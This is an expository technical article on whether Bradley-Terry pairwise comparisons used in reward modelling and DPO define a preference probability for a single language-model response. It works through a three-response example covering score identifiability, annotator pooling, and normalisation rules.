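# Whether Bradley-Terry comparisons define a preference probability for a single response

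## Comparisons, scores and the probabilities a language model assigns

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that one thing beats another in a contest. Each chess player, wine or piece of text has a positive number called its strength, and its chance of beating another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Statisticians have used the formula for about a century to turn records of wins and losses into ratings. Chatbot developers now use it to turn people's comparisons of two answers to the same question into a score for each answer, and then train the chatbot towards answers with high scores. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry as the default way to learn a score from pairwise data.

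The Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability only for each pair of answers. After comparing answers, developers often want to draw a single answer at random, accept it, or state how good it is, which requires a probability for that one answer.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and these probabilities sum to 1. One special token marks the end of the text. A response y is a whole token sequence, ending included, and its probability is the product of the steps:

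π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(end | x, y₁, …, y_N)

This is the chain rule of probability, and *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) gives it in this form, with an explicit factor for the ending. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, and the model stops after them with probability 0.8, the whole answer has probability 0.144. Pretraining fits these step probabilities to human text by minimising the sum of −log π(next token | everything before it), a loss that *Thinking into the Future* (2026) derives from the same product.

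Because the token probabilities at each step sum to 1, their products over all possible responses normally sum to 1 as well, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) notes. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) studies the exception, in which some of the probability goes to texts that never end. Suppose a model stops at step n, if it gets that far, with probability 1/(n+1)². The probabilities at each step still sum to 1, but half the time the text never ends, so the probabilities of the finite responses sum to only 1/2. A hard limit on length prevents this. A language model then defines a *distribution over responses*, meaning probabilities for all possible responses that sum to 1, and writing one token at a time draws a sample from it.

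The probability a language model assigns to a complete response is tiny for any text of ordinary length. If every token in a 200-token answer had probability 0.8, the whole answer would have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The model has to spread its probability over an enormous number of alternatives, so a value this small doesn't mean the answer is bad.

### Comparisons and grades

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of collecting comparisons. Developers start with a language model already fine-tuned on good example answers, called the *base model* and written π0. The model produces two responses to a prompt, and a human labeller marks the better one. Sometimes labellers rank a longer list instead, and developers break the ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses yields six comparisons.

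These labels reflect the *pairwise win probability* P(y ≻ y'), the probability that a judge prefers y to y' for the same prompt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the chance that an annotator drawn at random from a population prefers y. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) instead describes the preference probability of an annotator, who may choose differently on different occasions. A value of 2/3 could therefore mean that two in three people always prefer y, or that each person prefers y two-thirds of the time. One anonymous label per pair cannot distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues also point out that many developers keep only the majority vote. A 2/3 preference then enters the data as a certainty.

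A *pointwise label* is a judgment of one response alone, such as a thumbs-up or a grade from 1 to 5. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) explains that if a developer trains a score on good/bad labels with the usual classification loss, applying the logistic function to the score gives a direct estimate of p(G = 1 | x, y), where G = 1 means that a judge calls the response good.

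The usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of grades is that people find comparing easier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a rater who may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but is still confident about which of two responses is more accurate. Some methods, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), train on thumbs-up data, but standard pipelines for learning a score use comparisons.

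### The Bradley-Terry formula

Write s(y) for the strength of a response. The first form of the formula is

P(y ≻ y') = s(y) / (s(y) + s(y'))

The second form uses the logarithm of the strength, r(x,y) = log s(y), which is the *Bradley-Terry score*. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by s(y) gives

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean an even contest, and a score lead of 1 means winning about 73% of the time.

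Take a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C.

| Response | Strength exp(r) | Score r | Base model π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1.79 | 0.1 |
| B | 3 | 1.10 | 0.3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The judge prefers A to B with probability 6/9 = 2/3, B to C with probability 3/4, and A to C with probability 6/7. The base model is most likely to write C, then B, then A, which is the reverse of the judge's order.

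Under the model, any two of the three win probabilities determine the third. The odds of A over B are 2 to 1 and the odds of B over C are 3 to 1, so the odds of A over C must be 6 to 1. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes how the statistician I. J. Good derived the model in 1955 from the single requirement that odds multiply in this way. Because of this requirement, no set of strengths can describe a judge who usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

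The Bradley-Terry formula is older than its name. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a model of comparative judgment in which each item produces a noisy impression and the stronger impression wins. Thurstone's noise was Gaussian, which leads to a slightly different curve from σ, though Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data about equally well. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived the strength formula in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929) to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had played more games than others, and he tried it on the New York tournament of 1924. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, the field was then mostly inactive for about 25 years, and the researchers who revived it may not have known of Zermelo's paper.

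Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes their recommendation to take logarithms because the resulting values "occur on a linear scale". In 1959 R. Duncan Luce extended the idea from pairs to choices from any set, as *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) recounts. Arpad Elo's chess ratings use the same formula.

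Fitting works today as it did for Zermelo, by maximum likelihood: choose the scores that make the observed results most probable. For comparisons with a winner y_w and a loser y_l, this means minimising

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

which is logistic regression on score differences. If A beats B in two comparisons out of three, the best fit puts their scores log 2 ≈ 0.69 apart, which gives back 2/3. If A and B meet once and A wins, there is no best fit, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for finite estimates. However one divides the items into two groups, each group must contain something that has beaten a member of the other.

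For a chess tournament that is often true, and a simple iteration by Zermelo finds the strengths. It starts with equal strengths and repeatedly replaces each player's strength with the player's number of wins divided by the sum, over the player's games, of 1/(own strength + opponent's strength). *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) studies a family of such updates, including one that typically converges much faster than the original.

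Comparisons of text rarely come close to meeting the condition, because a typical response appears in very few comparisons. Developers therefore train a neural network, the *reward model*, to compute r(x,y) from the text itself, instead of estimating a separate score for each response. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs one number. What it learns from one pair carries over to others, including responses that no one has compared. This makes the method usable, but most scores are extrapolations.

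### From scores to a trained model

Dumoulin and colleagues draw attention to a change of viewpoint at this stage. In pretraining, developers treat the language model as a probability distribution and fit it to human text. In preference training they treat it as a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and look for the policy that earns the most reward. The standard objective for a prompt x is to choose the distribution π that maximises

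J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0), with y drawn from π

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the base model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π0(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β > 0 sets the price of moving. (Conventions differ: Halpern and colleagues write the coefficient as 1/β, so a large β in their formulas corresponds to a small one here.)

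This problem has an exact solution, the *tilted distribution*:

q(y | x) = π0(y | x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π0(y | x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses. The proof is short. Take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives r = β log(q/π0) + β log Z. Put this into J and the π0 terms cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ q)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second has its maximum, zero, when π = q. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) and *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) both interpret this result as an update of beliefs, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

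In the example with β = 1, the weights are 0.1 × 6, 0.3 × 3 and 0.6 × 1. Dividing by their sum, 2.1, gives probabilities of 2/7 for A, 3/7 for B and 2/7 for C. B is the most probable response under the tilted distribution, although the judge likes A best and the base model writes C most often. The result depends heavily on β, even when the judge's preferences stay the same. At β = 2 the probabilities are about 0.18, 0.38 and 0.44, so C is the most probable. At β = 1/2 they are about 0.52, 0.39 and 0.09, so A is the most probable.

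With three responses Z(x) is easy to compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ sequences of length 100, so nobody computes it by adding up terms. Reinforcement learning gets around this by sampling responses and adjusting the model step by step. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid the separate reward model as well. In the expression r = β log(q/π0) + β log Z, the last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out of any difference between two scores. Substituting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the model in training π in place of q, gives the loss for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO):

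L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w | x)/π0(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π0(y_l | x)) ) ]

The average is taken over the recorded comparisons. A response's score is based on how much training has raised its probability relative to the base model. At the optimum in the example, with β = 1, A has risen from 0.1 to 2/7, a factor of 2.86, and B from 0.3 to 3/7, a factor of 1.43. The first factor is twice the second, which gives P(A ≻ B) = 2/3. But the model still generates B 1.5 times as often as A, so treating its sampling probabilities as a measure of the judge's preference would rank A and B in the wrong order.

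### An event or a distribution

The phrase "the probability that a judge prefers this response" can stand for two different kinds of number.

One kind is an *event probability*, the chance that something happens to a given response. The probability of a thumbs-up, p(G = 1 | x, y), is an example. Suppose that, separately from the comparisons, a second judge looks at each response alone and approves of A with probability 0.9, B with 0.6 and C with 0.3. These probabilities can sum to 1.8 because each concerns a separate yes-or-no question. A prompt with a hundred excellent responses could have a hundred event probabilities close to 1.

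The other kind of probability is a response's share of a distribution over responses. These shares sum to 1, so a response's share shrinks when good alternatives are added, even if nobody's opinion of it has changed. A language model can sample from a distribution, but not from a list of approval rates, which need not sum to 1.

Bayes' rule leads from the first kind to the second:

p(y | x, G = 1) = π0(y | x) · p(G = 1 | x, y) / p(G = 1 | x)

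Wang and colleagues take the left-hand side as the goal of preference training, as do Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024) in *BRAIn*. It is the distribution of responses left after drawing from the base model and discarding those the judge rejects. In the example, 100 draws give about 10 of A, 30 of B and 60 of C. The judge accepts about 9 of A and 18 each of B and C. That leaves 45 responses, with shares of 0.2 for A and 0.4 each for B and C.

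The base model can't be left out here. If it had written the three responses equally often, the same approval rates would have given shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that all responses are equally common to begin with, which is harmless for three responses. But there is no uniform distribution over all strings of any length, and a uniform distribution over strings up to a fixed length would put nearly all its probability on gibberish.

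Someone who knows the shares and the base model can work out the ratios between the approval rates, but not the rates themselves. A stricter judge with approval rates of 0.45, 0.3 and 0.15 would leave the same shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, with half as many survivors.

This calculation took the approval rates as given, but comparison data don't provide them. Wang et al. and Pandey et al. agree on the Bayes step but use different rules to derive p(G = 1 | x, y) from Bradley-Terry scores.

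None of the numbers in this example is a preference probability for response A alone. A beats B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 6/7, but each of these probabilities depends on the opponent. A's strength of 6 involves no opponent, but it isn't a probability, and multiplying all three strengths by ten would leave every comparison probability unchanged. The base model assigns A a probability of 0.1, which doesn't reflect the judge's preferences. The tilted probability of 2/7 reflects both the judge and the base model, and it changes with β.

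## What pairwise probabilities determine and what they leave open

Even if a developer knew every pairwise win probability for a prompt exactly, there might be no Bradley-Terry scores that reproduce them. If one set of scores does reproduce them, so do infinitely many others.

### When Bradley-Terry scores exist

For two responses to the same prompt, let

ℓ(y, y') = log [ P(y ≻ y') / P(y' ≻ y) ]

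be the log-odds that the judge prefers y. Under the Bradley-Terry model this equals the score difference r(y) − r(y'), leaving out the prompt x to keep the formulas short. Around a cycle of comparisons, every score then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is zero:

ℓ(A,B) + ℓ(B,C) + ℓ(C,A) = 0

In the example with strengths 6, 3 and 1, this is log 2 + log 3 − log 6 = 0.

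The converse also holds. Suppose all win probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of three responses. Pick any response z and define r(y) = ℓ(y, z). For any other two responses y and y', the cycle from y to y' to z and back gives ℓ(y,y') + ℓ(y',z) − ℓ(y,z) = 0, so ℓ(y,y') = r(y) − r(y'), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the data lack some pairs, the log-odds must also sum to zero around longer cycles. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the converse for this case by adding up log-odds along a chain of comparisons from y to z. The cycle condition guarantees that every chain gives the same total.

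This is Good's requirement that odds multiply, written with logarithms. Hamilton and colleagues also give a form without logarithms, the "product rule" of Luce and Suppes. It requires the three results "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" to have the same joint probability as the three reverse results. In the example, both probabilities are 1/14.

For ten responses, Bradley-Terry derives 45 pairwise probabilities from only nine independent score differences, so the probabilities must satisfy 36 equations exactly. A judge can violate these equations and still have a clear ranking. Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probability 2/3, B to C with probability 3/4, and A to C with probability 3/4. The judge ranks A first, B second and C third, but the odds of A over C are 3 to 1, while Bradley-Terry requires 6 to 1.

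*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) distinguishes this situation, in which scores can represent the ranking but not the probabilities, from a Condorcet cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A), in which they can represent neither. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) uses a cycle of three responses as its standard counterexample to Bradley-Terry. If each preference in the cycle has probability p, the log-odds sum to 3 log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero only when p = 1/2.

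An equivalent test starts from the recorded data. Let D(y, y') be the probability that a record for this prompt has y as the winner and y' as the loser. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry scores exist if and only if some positive function h satisfies

D(y, y') / D(y', y) = h(y) / h(y')

for every pair in the data. The left side is the odds that y wins. If scores exist, h = exp(r) satisfies the equation, and if h exists, r = log h gives the scores. So h is just the strength of the response.

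By this factorisation, drawing the winner from a distribution p₊ and, independently, the loser from a distribution p₋ produces Bradley-Terry data with h = p₊/p₋. For example, suppose losers are drawn uniformly from A, B and C, and winners with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ratios are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, which are in the proportion 6 : 3 : 1, so the records have the same win probabilities as before. Drawing losers from the base model (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and winners from its tilted distribution at β = 1 (2/7, 3/7, 2/7) also gives 6 : 3 : 1. The pairwise probabilities therefore don't determine which distribution the winners came from.

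Independence between winner and loser is sufficient but not necessary. Ordinary labelling, in which the judge picks the winner from a given pair, usually makes the two dependent even if the judge follows Bradley-Terry perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues treat strong dependence as a warning sign, for example when someone produces the winner by editing the loser. A direct check would need cycles of comparisons, which text data often lack. If each response appears in only one pair, the cycle condition rules nothing out.

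### Pooling several judges

Even if every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, the average of their preference probabilities usually doesn't. Suppose the judge from the example labels half the data and a second annotator, who picks at random, labels the other half. The second annotator also follows the model, with equal strengths for all three responses.

| Comparison | First annotator | Second annotator | Average | Odds |
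|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2/3 | 1/2 | 7/12 | 7 : 5 |
| B over C | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 5 : 3 |
| A over C | 6/7 | 1/2 | 19/28 | 19 : 9 |

The first two rows require odds of 7/5 × 5/3 = 7/3, or about 2.33, for A over C. The actual odds are about 2.11, so no scores fit the pooled data exactly. Pooling labels averages the annotators' probabilities, which breaks the cycle condition here because the logistic function is nonlinear. Averaging their log-odds would have preserved it.

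Pooling the rankings of three annotators can create a Condorcet cycle. If their rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that the probability of a cycle approaches one as the pool of annotators grows. That can't be true of every population, since annotators who all share one ranking never produce a cycle.

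Some populations satisfy the Bradley-Terry model. One sufficient assumption, given in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), is that each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each response, and that the difference between two such biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators. This assumption describes a smooth spread of opinion, so a population split into two distinct camps generally won't satisfy it.

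Disagreement can also cause a separate problem, even when the cycle condition holds. If two annotators have exactly opposite tastes, every pooled probability is 1/2, and equal scores reproduce it perfectly but are useless for predicting what either annotator will choose. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the loss of any single Bradley-Terry model when the population consists of several groups, and the bound rises as the groups' win probabilities move apart. The paper proposes a separate score for each group.

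Pairwise data may not be enough to find the groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identifying the distribution of preferences among differing annotators requires rankings of at least three responses. For example, suppose half the people in one population rank A-B-C and half rank C-B-A, while in another population half rank B-A-C and half rank C-A-B. Every pairwise probability is 1/2 in both populations. But if people chose from all three responses, nobody in the first population would choose B, and half of the second population would.

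### Judges with limited attention

A single judge can break the cycle condition too, by noticing some differences more easily than others. Xing models this by writing the observed log-odds as

ℓ(y, y') = η(y, y') + β(y, y') · (R(y) − R(y'))

R is the value the judge would assign after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β (not the KL penalty coefficient) measures how much attention the judge gives the comparison, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the answer shown first. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no default tendencies, the scores are βR and the condition holds, but the condition generally fails if attention varies.

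Suppose the considered values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The flaws in C are obvious next to B but hard to spot next to A, and the difference between A and B is subtle. The judge prefers A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The majority favours the better response in every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks B above A and gives B about a 53% chance of beating A.

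When no exact scores exist, the fitting procedure still returns the closest Bradley-Terry probabilities, without any warning. Halpern and colleagues explain that when pairs are sampled evenly, the resulting order follows each response's average win probability. That average is 60% for A and 64% for B, because B is so likely to beat C, so B ranks above A. More labels of the same kind would only make this wrong ranking more certain.

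A judge can pass the cycle test without making a considered judgment, because a bonus always given to a familiar format becomes part of the score. Xing also shows that, given suitable defaults, any proposed values R can explain any set of win probabilities. A 50–50 split may mean that two responses are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw nobody noticed. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which response is better.

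Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. After removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs remained. The part of the log-odds that no scores can represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where Bradley-Terry was true (p = 0.008). Bradley-Terry is therefore false for these data, but only slightly. The best scores lost about 0.003 bits per comparison, and some of that loss was due to sampling noise. Counting ties as half-wins weakened the result to p = 0.06. The votes also don't show that attention caused the deviation, because they pool many prompts and voters, which can produce the same pattern.

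### Near-certain preferences

When scores do exist, a developer can use them to infer the result of a comparison nobody has made. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that such inferences can be very unstable. Suppose that, in the data, i beats k with probability 0.99 and k beats j with probability 0.02. Multiplying the odds, 99 and 1/49, gives i about a 67% chance of beating j.

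If a trained model is off by 1% on the first probability and learns 0.9801 instead of 0.99, the odds fall from 99 to about 49, and the inferred probability that i beats j drops to 0.50. If it learns 0.9999, the odds rise to 9,999. Xu and Kankanhalli give the inferred probability in that case as about 0.96, but their formula yields 0.995. With either figure, one model rates i and j as evenly matched and the other rates i as almost certain to win, even though the two models give nearly the same probabilities for the training comparisons.

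The rate of change explains this. Holding the second probability fixed,

∂P(i ≻ j) / ∂P(i ≻ k) = P(i ≻ j)(1 − P(i ≻ j)) / [ P(i ≻ k)(1 − P(i ≻ k)) ]

The denominator is tiny when i almost always beats k. Here, a small error in the known probability becomes an error about 22 times as large in the inferred one. Such errors are hard to avoid because, in 100 comparisons, a win probability of 0.98 produces about two losses and one of 0.9999 almost always produces none.

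Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether the effect appears in a language model trained with DPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on made-up preferences among dogs, cats and birds. One pair always had a 99% preference, another never appeared in the training data, and they varied the preference for the third in steps of 5 percentage points. The model's learned preferences sometimes jumped from near 0 to near 1 between steps. Not all the jumps occurred where the formula predicts high sensitivity, and they suspect that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training account for the rest.

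### Scores have no fixed zero

Now set all these problems aside and assume that exact Bradley-Terry scores exist. Add any function c(x) of the prompt to them, so that r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x). Then

r'(x,y) − r'(x,y') = r(x,y) + c(x) − r(x,y') − c(x) = r(x,y) − r(x,y')

and no pairwise probability changes. The training loss, which depends only on these differences, doesn't change either, as Zhao also proves. This is the only freedom when chains of comparisons connect all the responses to a prompt. Since σ never takes the same value twice, two sets of scores with the same win probabilities must have the same differences, and so can differ only by a constant for each prompt. The unit of the scores, unlike their zero, is fixed: doubling every score in the example would raise P(A ≻ B) from 2/3 to 4/5.

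Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies the strengths by exp(c(x)). Making all strengths in the example ten times as large leaves the pairwise probabilities unchanged, but it changes the result of applying the logistic function to a single score. The pairwise probabilities therefore don't justify reading that result as the probability that the response is good.

| Response | σ(r), strengths 6, 3, 1 | σ(r), strengths 60, 30, 10 |
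|---|---|---|
| A | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 | 60/61 ≈ 0.98 |
| B | 3/4 = 0.75 | 30/31 ≈ 0.97 |
| C | 1/2 = 0.50 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 |

Both columns describe the same judge, yet with a suitable multiplier, σ(r(x,y)) for any one response could be any number between 0 and 1. So σ(r(x,y)) on its own is not a probability of anything. It equals the probability of beating C in the first column only because C's score there is zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likewise warns that a single score has no probabilistic meaning of its own, and that uses such as safety filters need additional calibration.

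Scores for different prompts aren't comparable either. Suppose a reward model gives an answer about cooking a score of 4 and an answer about tax law a score of 1. Subtracting 5 from the scores of all the cooking answers would reverse the order and fit the comparisons equally well. A trained network does output particular numbers, but the comparison loss doesn't set a common zero point across prompts. A developer who keeps every response with a score above 2 may therefore be selecting for certain prompts as much as for good responses. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study this kind of ambiguity for several sources of data and stress that it remains even with infinite data.

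Standard preference training avoids the problem because c(x) multiplies every weight for a prompt in the tilted distribution by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalised. As Wang and colleagues point out, it doesn't cancel if the developer first transforms the scores nonlinearly. Suppose a developer multiplies the base model's probabilities by σ(r), as though σ(r) were an approval rate, and renormalises. Strengths of 6, 3 and 1 give A, B and C probabilities of about 0.14, 0.37 and 0.49. Strengths of 60, 30 and 10 represent the same preferences but produce a different language model, with probabilities of about 0.11, 0.31 and 0.58.

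### Why good/bad labels are different

Labels on single responses do fix the zero. Suppose judges approve of a response with probability p, and a model predicts q. The average cross-entropy loss is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Its derivative is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the loss has its only minimum at q = p. A loss that is minimized by predicting the true probability is called a *proper scoring rule*. If the model computes q = σ(f), f approaches the log-odds of approval with enough data and a flexible enough network.

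The second judge in the earlier example approved of response A with probability 0.9, so the correct f is log 9, with an average loss of 0.325. Multiplying the odds by ten, as in the table above, would raise the prediction to 0.989 and the average loss on the labels to 0.461, even though this shift doesn't change the comparison probabilities.

The estimate still depends on who gave the labels and what they understood by "good". It also depends on keeping the true mix of labels. If a developer discards half of the thumbs-down labels to balance the data, the odds of approval double, and a response with a true approval rate of 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.75.

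### What would fix the zero point

A developer who already has comparison scores could fix the zero in several ways.

- **A reference response.** If one response to each prompt has score zero by definition, σ(r) becomes the probability of beating it.
- **An option to reject everything.** Annotators choose the best response or say that none is acceptable, and the score of rejection is set to zero.
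- **Some good/bad labels.** These can calibrate existing scores, for example by fitting σ(a·r + b). A single b for all prompts assumes that the reward model has the same zero everywhere, which is exactly what comparisons don't guarantee.
- **Comparisons across prompts.** Asking whether one answer suits its question better than another answer suits a different question would link the zeros of the two prompts, though it would still leave one overall constant free.

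Requiring the scores for each prompt to average zero would also make them unique, but it adds no information about whether a response is good. The best of five terrible answers would still have a positive score.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, develop the second option by treating rejection as one more alternative with its own strength. Suppose that strength is 2 in the running example. An annotator who sees only one response accepts A with probability 6/8, B with probability 3/5 and C with probability 1/3. If the annotator sees A and B together, the probabilities of choosing A, choosing B and rejecting both are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The odds of A against rejection are 3 to 1 in both cases, so A's score is log 3. Multiplying all four strengths by ten doesn't change the probabilities or the score. This assumes that adding alternatives never changes the odds between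 the existing ones. The standard for rejection can also vary between prompts, since people may be stricter about a factual question than about a poem.

A fixed zero matters for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. With ordinary scores, the system always returns a response, even if all of them are bad. In experiments by Rho and Lee, the system returned more than twice as many unacceptable responses when N was 32 as when N was 1. Their method, which can decline to answer, reduced such failures by 70%. Annotators sometimes already provide the information needed to set a zero. The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset had a label for "neither response is valid", but its developers used it only to decide which examples to discard.

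## Normalising scores over all possible responses

Comparisons fix the strengths of the responses to a prompt only up to a common factor. Dividing each strength by the total removes that factor:

p(y | x) = exp(r(x,y)) / Σ exp(r(x,y')), summing over all responses y'

Dividing each response's strength by the sum of all the strengths gives the *choice distribution*. In the running example, strengths of 6, 3 and 1 give A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and so do strengths of 60, 30 and 10. These probabilities sum to 1, so a model could sample responses from them. They also reproduce the pairwise probabilities. For example, the probability that A is preferred to B is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3) = 2/3.

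A's 0.6 is a share, not an approval rate: five equally terrible answers would get 0.2 each, and so would five equally excellent ones.

### Luce's choice axiom

People usually interpret A's 0.6 as the chance that a judge choosing among all three responses would pick A. Pairwise probabilities don't imply this without a further assumption. *Luce's choice axiom* is the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. If the odds of A against B are 2 to 1 when the judge sees only those two, they remain 2 to 1 when C is added.

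The formula follows quickly. Let P(y | S) be the probability of choosing y from a set S. By the axiom, P(y | S)/P(z | S) = s(y)/s(z) for any two members of S. Summing both sides over y gives 1/P(z | S) = Σ s(y)/s(z), so

P(z | S) = s(z) / Σ s(y), summing over all y in S

The *Plackett–Luce model* extends this to rankings. The judge picks a favourite from the full set, then a favourite from the rest, and so on. The ranking A-B-C has probability 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45.

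A judge can follow Bradley-Terry in every pair and still break the axiom. Suppose a judge given three responses compares two at random and then compares the winner with the third. Using the pairwise probabilities from the example, this judge chooses A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08. The difference from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is small, but no amount of pairwise data could reveal it.

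The difference can also be large. In the earlier example, where the population is split between the rankings A-B-C and C-B-A, the choice distribution gives each response a probability of 1/3, although B is nobody's first choice.

### An annotator's implicit distribution

Dumoulin and colleagues suppose that an annotator already has an *implicit preference distribution* p* over responses and prefers y to y' with probability p*(y)/(p*(y) + p*(y')). They prove that Bradley-Terry training then recovers p* from comparisons, given unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model.

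The proof starts from the training loss, which equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the annotator's win probabilities and the model's. The loss is lowest when this divergence is zero for every pair, as long as every pair can appear in the data. Equal win probabilities mean equal differences:

log p*(y) − log p*(y') = r(y) − r(y')

So r = log p* plus a constant, and normalising exp(r) gives p*.

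The argument depends mostly on the assumption that p* exists. Any strengths with a finite total can be normalised, so data that fit Bradley-Terry always fit some p*, whether or not the annotator has anything like a distribution in mind.

A procedure that uses only pairwise choices gives p* a concrete meaning. Dumoulin and colleagues cite psychology experiments that built a sampling algorithm around people's choices. In a simple version, a person keeps one response, compares it with a random challenger, keeps the winner, and repeats. If the challengers come uniformly from A, B and C, the person holds A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. At these frequencies, switches from A to B are as common as switches from B to A, because 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.3 × 2/3, and the same holds for the other pairs.

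The result depends on where the challengers come from. If the base model generates them, the long-run frequencies are proportional to π0(y) · s(y). The same pairwise preferences then produce the tilted distribution with β = 1, which has probabilities 0.286, 0.429 and 0.286.

### Other rules that fit the same comparisons

Annotators might have a distribution in mind but use it differently. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) assumes that there is an ideal language model π*, and that annotators compare its probabilities after raising them to a power γ:

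P(y ≻ y') = π*(y)^γ / (π*(y)^γ + π*(y')^γ)

Under this rule π* is proportional to exp(r/γ). With γ = 1/2, the example's strengths become 36, 9 and 1, so the ideal model would write A 78% of the time instead of 60%. The comparisons don't determine the right value of γ, so developers choose it by hand, typically between 0 and 1.

Dumoulin and colleagues describe a wider family of rules, which they call *preference behavior distribution equations*:

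P(y ≻ y') = σ(Ω(y) − Ω(y')), where Ω(y) = f(y) · log p(y) + g(y) and f(y) > 0

Luce's rule has f = 1 and g = 0. If the annotator and the model in training use the same f and g, the training optimum is again π = p*. At the optimum the two versions of Ω differ by a constant C, so p*(y) = π(y) · exp(C/f(y)). A nonzero C would make p* either larger than π everywhere or smaller everywhere, but both distributions sum to 1, so C must be zero.

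The following table applies four such rules to the example. Every row reproduces the same pairwise probabilities of 2/3, 3/4 and 6/7.

| Assumed rule | Ω(y) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule | log p | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Power rule, γ = 1/2 | ½ log p | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Improvement on the base model, β = 1 | log p − log π0 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Equal blend with the base model | 2 log p − log π0 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

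DPO uses the third rule, with f = β and g = −β log π0. If the annotator follows Luce's rule instead, the optimum satisfies β log(π/π0) = log p* + constant, which gives

π(y) ∝ π0(y) · p*(y)^(1/β)

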